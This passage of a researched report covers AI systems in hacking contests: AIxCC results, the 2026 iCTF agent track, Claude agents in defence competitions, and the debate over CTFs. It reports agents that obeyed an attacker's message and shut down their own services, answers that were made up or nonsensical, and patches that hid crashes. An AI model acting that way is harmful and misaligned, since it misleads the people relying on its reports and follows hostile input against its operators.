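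Shellphish came fifth. It scored close to the second-placed team on proofs but got about half as many points for patches. All 11 of its counted patches were correct, while Team Atlanta got 31 of 37 right. Shellphish had the highest share of correct submissions overall, at 94.83%, according to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

This accuracy did very little for Shellphish's score. The fourth-placed team got fewer than a quarter of its 60 patches right and lost 13.5 points as a result, but still finished almost 18 points ahead of Shellphish. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that Shellphish's perfect record is partly due to strict filtering and to which flaws the system happened to patch.

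According to the study, Shellphish's own post-mortem also reported several technical faults, including a wrong setting for the language-model budget. ARTIPHISHELL spent $2,900 of its $50,000 credit, a tenth of what Team Atlanta's system spent. The setting probably explains a good part of the low spending, although nobody has worked out how many points the team lost because of it. By contrast, the team used language models very heavily while building the system, as UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* describes.

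Nearly every team's system broke down in some way. Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because the Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. The winner's system failed on every task from one Java project. Team Atlanta also recalls a close call before the final, when it discovered that its system would skip patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, just as the organisers were adding "ossfuzz" to project names. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the gap in scores, so it's impossible to tell from a low score whether a team's methods were weak or its system had stopped working.

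They also tested how hard the flaws were. In laboratory conditions, with about the resources a finalist had, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including three quarters of those in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Given a proof and a crash report for each flaw, a simple patching agent correctly fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33. A team that reliably did only this would have finished in the top three. The flaws in curl were also fairly straightforward, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer.

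The finalists' systems did better than these baselines in some respects. Six of the seven found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, mostly with the help of language models, which could work out what a complicated check required. Patching was less dependable than it appears from the totals. Experts reviewed the baseline patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the simpler agent's 57, often because the patch hid the crash without fixing its cause.

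### DARPA's totals and Vigna's claims

At the announcement, Carney's slides listed 70 planted flaws, of which the finalists had found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later recounted and found that 63 had been planted, the same number that Zhang and colleagues use. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the main text describes it as a share of the flaws found, which would be 80% (43 of 54). These totals combine the results of seven systems, and no single system came close to them.

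The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, and the study counts 25. Neither explains the difference, though the study came later and its authors had the full contest database.

The best-known figure is the cost of about $152 a task. Carney's slides define a task as any success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a linked report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes, but the study's tables contain only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA probably counted the duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost is roughly $830 a task.

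In its statement after the final, the ACTION AI Institute described the $152 as the average cost to "identify and patch a vulnerability", which is much more than Carney's definition covers. Shellphish itself spent $57,800 and produced 11 correct patches, or about $5,250 each, although that money also paid for finding vulnerabilities and proving they existed. The institute also called the system's patches "mathematically sound", but Zhang and colleagues describe checking them with tests, fuzzing and review by a language model, none of which proves a patch correct.

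Vigna said in the same statement that such systems offer "a scalable path" to protecting the world's software for far less money than it takes today. That may well be true, but the contest didn't test it. No human team worked on the same code, so the systems' costs can't be compared with a human team's, and the competing teams had little reason to save money they had been given for the contest.

The institute said a dedicated startup would turn ARTIPHISHELL into a commercial product. Outsiders can also try the system, since AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* shows that all seven finalists released their code. Some of the other systems have since found flaws outside the contest. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, credits Team Atlanta with 25 flaws in 16 projects. It credits 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished one place below Shellphish, with 12 in and around the Linux kernel and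 ten in other software.

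## The 2026 iCTF: AI agents as contestants, and Vigna's view of what follows

Shellphish's specialists had built ARTIPHISHELL, a team of AI agents, for a government contest. For the 2026 iCTF, the organisers asked students to write their own agents. The iCTF ran from 9 to 13 March, with separate tracks for high schools and undergraduates, and kept the puzzle format adopted in 2023.

Shellphish and the ACTION Institute's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026), a set of slides for entrants, describes three kinds of task. In the data challenges, students looked for the flag in a file they downloaded. In the service challenges, they had to steal it from a program on a remote server. In the agent challenges, which were new, they wrote an agent in Agentish, a framework that Shellphish and ACTION developed, and uploaded it to the contest's server, where it had to find the flag on its own.

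The slides refer students to example agents but don't describe what Agentish provides, such as which language model the agents use or which tools they can call. The choice of model matters in this kind of contest. At DEF CON in August, teams in AI Village's *HalCTF* also submitted agents that worked alone. Those agents sent their requests to a central model service, which presumably stopped teams from winning just by paying for a better model.

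According to the ACTION Institute (2026), the high schools had 39 tasks, 16 of them for agents, and submitted 310 flags. The institute gives the same figures for the undergraduates as it did for 2024, including the 284 correct flags, probably because someone reused the old announcement without updating them. It doesn't give the number of agent tasks in the undergraduate track.

### Anthropic's unmanned entry

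The institute lists bi0s, a team from Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India, as the undergraduate winner, ahead of teams from Germany and Mexico. But Vigna said in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 155* (2026), which the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning announced on 1 April, that a "completely unmanned" entry from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had beaten every undergraduate team. Anthropic was sponsoring the contest, so the organisers had let it connect whatever agent it wanted. The podcast's host, Gary McGraw, said that didn't seem fair.

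The published results don't mention this entry, although they acknowledge Anthropic's support for the high-school prizes. Vigna gave no score and didn't name the model, so it's impossible to tell how far ahead the entry finished, or whether it solved tasks that the students couldn't. It's also unclear whether the students could use AI on the ordinary tasks. If they could, Anthropic's agent was competing against teams that were partly automated.

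Vigna also told McGraw that AI had solved one task in 58 seconds, but he did not specify whose AI it was. The organisers tried to design tasks that people could solve and AI could not.

### What Vigna thinks is left for people

Vigna told BIML that his real interest is in systems that work with no human involved. In contests between people, he said, "you always have the superstar hacker that makes the team win". When no people take part, he argued, the result shows what software and its methods of analysis can do. But people still design the systems before the contest, and a brilliant designer could affect the result as much as a superstar hacker.

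Vigna seems to accept this, because he thinks the skill has largely moved to the design. A good hacker now has to understand what language models do well and badly, and which tools to give them. He said a model becomes useless with 55 tools but can be very effective with the right three. Choosing them takes knowledge of security, and he agreed with McGraw that a salesperson couldn't do it. He then raised a complication himself, which was that an agent had just won at the iCTF with nobody guiding it.

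Vigna expects people to remain better than AI at finding logic flaws. A program has a logic flaw when its code works as written but the idea behind it is bad, or when someone can use its functions in a way the author never intended. His example is a social network where people share the secret words that protect their cryptocurrency. A language model asked to build this would probably just build it, perhaps with very tidy code. Spotting the problem requires knowing what the program was meant to do and what people would do with it.

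He therefore thinks AI systems will compete with each other over memory errors, while human hackers look for flaws such as a broken procedure for renewing a contract. He would also like language models to ask programmers what they intended. For example, if the order of two function calls changes the result, the model could ask which result the programmer wanted.

Vigna compared the fight over memory errors to the process inside ARTIPHISHELL, where one agent wrote a patch, another tried to break it, and the first tried again. Matteo Wong describes a similar cycle in "Chatbots are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals", an Atlantic article for which he interviewed Vigna and the computer scientist Dawn Song. In the passage that the ACTION Institute quotes, Wong argues that AI makes intrusions harder to prevent but can also find and patch flaws, and that attackers can then use it to look for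 flaws in the patches.

### Puzzles and live defence

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave people and autonomous AI agents the same tasks at the same time. They ran a 24-hour puzzle contest on a university campus, with 17 new tasks and 95 players. They also tested four agent programs, each with three Claude models. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model fees.

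That is impressive, but the comparison slightly favors the agents, because a real entrant would have had to pick one combination in advance. Many of the players were also beginners. Of the 41 in the study, 17 had never played in a CTF and 19 had played in one to four.

The study supports much of what Vigna said about tools. Agents did best when they could plan far ahead and work interactively with their tools, while those with a fixed set of tools soon stopped making progress. But with a weaker model, the programs all did about equally badly, so careful design couldn't make up for a poor model. The study gives less support to Vigna's belief that the designer needs to know security well. Players who knew little about CTFs but were experienced with AI got competitive scores, while players with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few tasks. The groups were small, though,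 and the players rated their own expertise.

Anthropic's agents did less well when they had to defend a network. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams spend two days keeping a network running and completing business tasks for the organisers while professional hackers attack the network. At the western regional contest in March 2026, two weeks after the iCTF, a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine.

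Qweary (2026), one of the attackers, reports in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* that the agents were worse than most student teams at keeping their services up. By Qweary's estimate, they completed more business tasks than all the students together, but the organisers found over half of the answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete. When the attackers sent the agents a message suggesting that they check some of their own services for tampering, the agents began shutting services down. Qweary had built an AI attack system for the event and so was not a neutral observer, but the final ranking doesn't depend on Qweary's opinion.

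Anthropic also entered the national final in April. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a team of up to 32 Claude agents playing against ten teams of eight students. The agents came seventh. The two hackers assigned to attack them also used Claude Code.

The format probably explains part of the difference. A puzzle stays the same while an agent works on it, and an agent can usually try again after a mistake. In live defence, the attackers react to what the agent does, and a bad repair takes a service offline. Anthropic made a similar distinction after its 2025 entries, noting that the attacks in the defence contests are live while the other contests have a fixed set of tasks. Claude came sixth of nine in the western regional that year, so a year of better models moved it up by one place. (The attackers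 in 2026 had AI too.)

But the opponents also differed. Each student team in the national final had won a regional contest, whereas the iCTF was open to any undergraduate team that the organisers had vetted. Task difficulty also matters a great deal within one format. Anthropic reports that in spring 2025 Claude solved 19 of 20 tasks in one puzzle contest and none in another, PlaidCTF. The 2026 results can't separate these explanations. That would require entering the same agent against the same students in both formats.

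In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box compared AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same 36 puzzles. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times as fast, but only a human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The strongest people could therefore still solve more puzzles, even though the format suits agents. The AI-assisted teams included people, so the result can't be compared directly with Vigna's account of an unmanned winner.

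In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used at least one AI agent, though that figure doesn't show how much the agents helped. Hack The Box's chief executive concludes that human judgement is becoming more important, but the company trains people and so has an interest in that conclusion.

A paper that Shapira (2026) summarises in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* provides some evidence for Vigna's view of logic flaws. Agents attempted 30 new tasks on breaking into websites. The best agents solved 19, and flaws in an application's business logic were a recurring problem. The agents' planner identified the flaw in 23 tasks, and only four of those attempts failed, so the main difficulty was finding the flaw. But the agents also struggled with some purely technical attacks, such as those that depend on two requests arriving at the same moment. Better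 tools could fix such weaknesses fairly soon.

### Results from later in 2026

In July, the first AI entrant in the final of Codegate, a South Korean hacking contest, came 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The winners relied on combining several AI models, which fits Vigna's idea that players now need to know how to use the tools.

The DEF CON final in August was again an attack-defence contest. Georgia Tech reported that Blue Water, a team made up of members of six other teams, won with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. The organisers had added a rule that let teams win back some of the points for a stolen flag if they found it in recorded network traffic, and one Blue Water member wrote and maintained a program to do this. The university's report doesn't mention AI, so it's unclear from the report how much of the work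 people did.

AI systems have improved a good deal since the spring contests. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Claude's seventh place in April is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do now. But the British test measured skill at attack, and defending a network against live opponents may still be harder.

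### Whether CTFs still train students

Kabir (2026), who has played for leading Australian and international teams, argues in *The CTF scene is dead* that agents have broken online contests that anyone can enter. A player can write a program that starts a separate Claude agent on every task, leave it running for an hour, and then work on the tasks the agents haven't solved. The ranking then measures how well teams automate and how much computing they can afford.

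Kabir thinks this hurts beginners most. They used to be able to solve more tasks at each CTF, place higher and join better teams. If automated teams fill the top of the table, beginners have a reason to use AI before they have developed the instincts it replaces, and they miss the struggle that would have taught them. Kabir accepts that people can still learn from puzzles, and recommends practice sites for that. The hardest finals are still difficult for AI, but this doesn't help much, because few people play in them and teams have to get through easier qualifying rounds first.

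Some results support this. At BSidesSF, a 2026 puzzle contest in San Francisco, 16 of 688 teams finished with the maximum score, according to Shapira. The team ranked first had several AI models work on each task at once. Because 16 teams had perfect scores, the ranking couldn't show which of them was best at security.

Vigna is more cheerful, and told BIML that players and organisers were adapting and that he found it exciting. But Kabir finds the advice to adapt infuriating unless somebody explains what contests should become.

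One possibility is to ban AI. Kabir considers a ban almost impossible to enforce online, but the organisers of RITSEC CTF tried it in 2026. Sylvie (2026), who was in charge of the tasks, reports that they disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Most were caught because they submitted flags that a language model had made up. The organisers also looked for suspiciously quick solutions and asked teams to explain their methods. Of CTFtime's top 50 teams, 36 took part, and all but 8 of them were disqualified. Anthropic staff ran one of the disqualified teams, and somebody from the company said it would add safeguards to stop this happening again.

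The organisers caught many offenders, which also shows how widespread the practice had become. They checked only the top of the table, and Sylvie doubts that their methods will work for long.

Bans on AI are easier to enforce in person. LakeCTF, run by the Swiss university EPFL, brought ten teams together in 2026 for an eight-hour final without AI. One of its founders told EPFL (2026) that players enjoyed the final and that differences in skill between teams were visible again. But an event for 80 people can't replace contests that hundreds of teams enter from home. UMassCTF (2026) instead kept a regular division and added an "Old Fashioned" one with the same tasks, for players who miss the traditional experience.

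Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, blames the format. The security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for contests that try something new. Debono argues that a puzzle is either solved or not, so once AI can solve nearly all of them, the ranking mostly reflects luck and spending. He would rather score how well each team does against the others. In one of his tasks, teams took apart a shooting game and wrote bots to play against each other. He sees attack-defence contests as a step in the right direction, but warns that they reward large teams and preparation, much of which AI can speed up. He also admits it isn't clear how to design tasks like his for subjects such as cryptography.

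Teachers can also make using AI part of the exercise, as the iCTF did with its agent tasks. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student contest that requires entrants to hand in their conversations with the model or a full record of what their agent did. A correct flag earns nothing if the record doesn't show how the team got it. In 2025 creativity counted for 50% of the score, solved tasks for 30% and presentation for 20%. These rules make it harder to get credit for pasting in an answer, but somebody has to read all the records, and a student can submit a complete one without understanding it.

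What students learn this way seems to depend on how they use the AI. Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 messages that players sent to an AI assistant. Some beginners used it to learn ideas they were missing and then solved tasks they couldn't otherwise have attempted. Others kept repeating the same request, hoping for a better answer. The study recorded scores and opinions, so it can't show whether any of these players could have solved a similar task a week later without the assistant.
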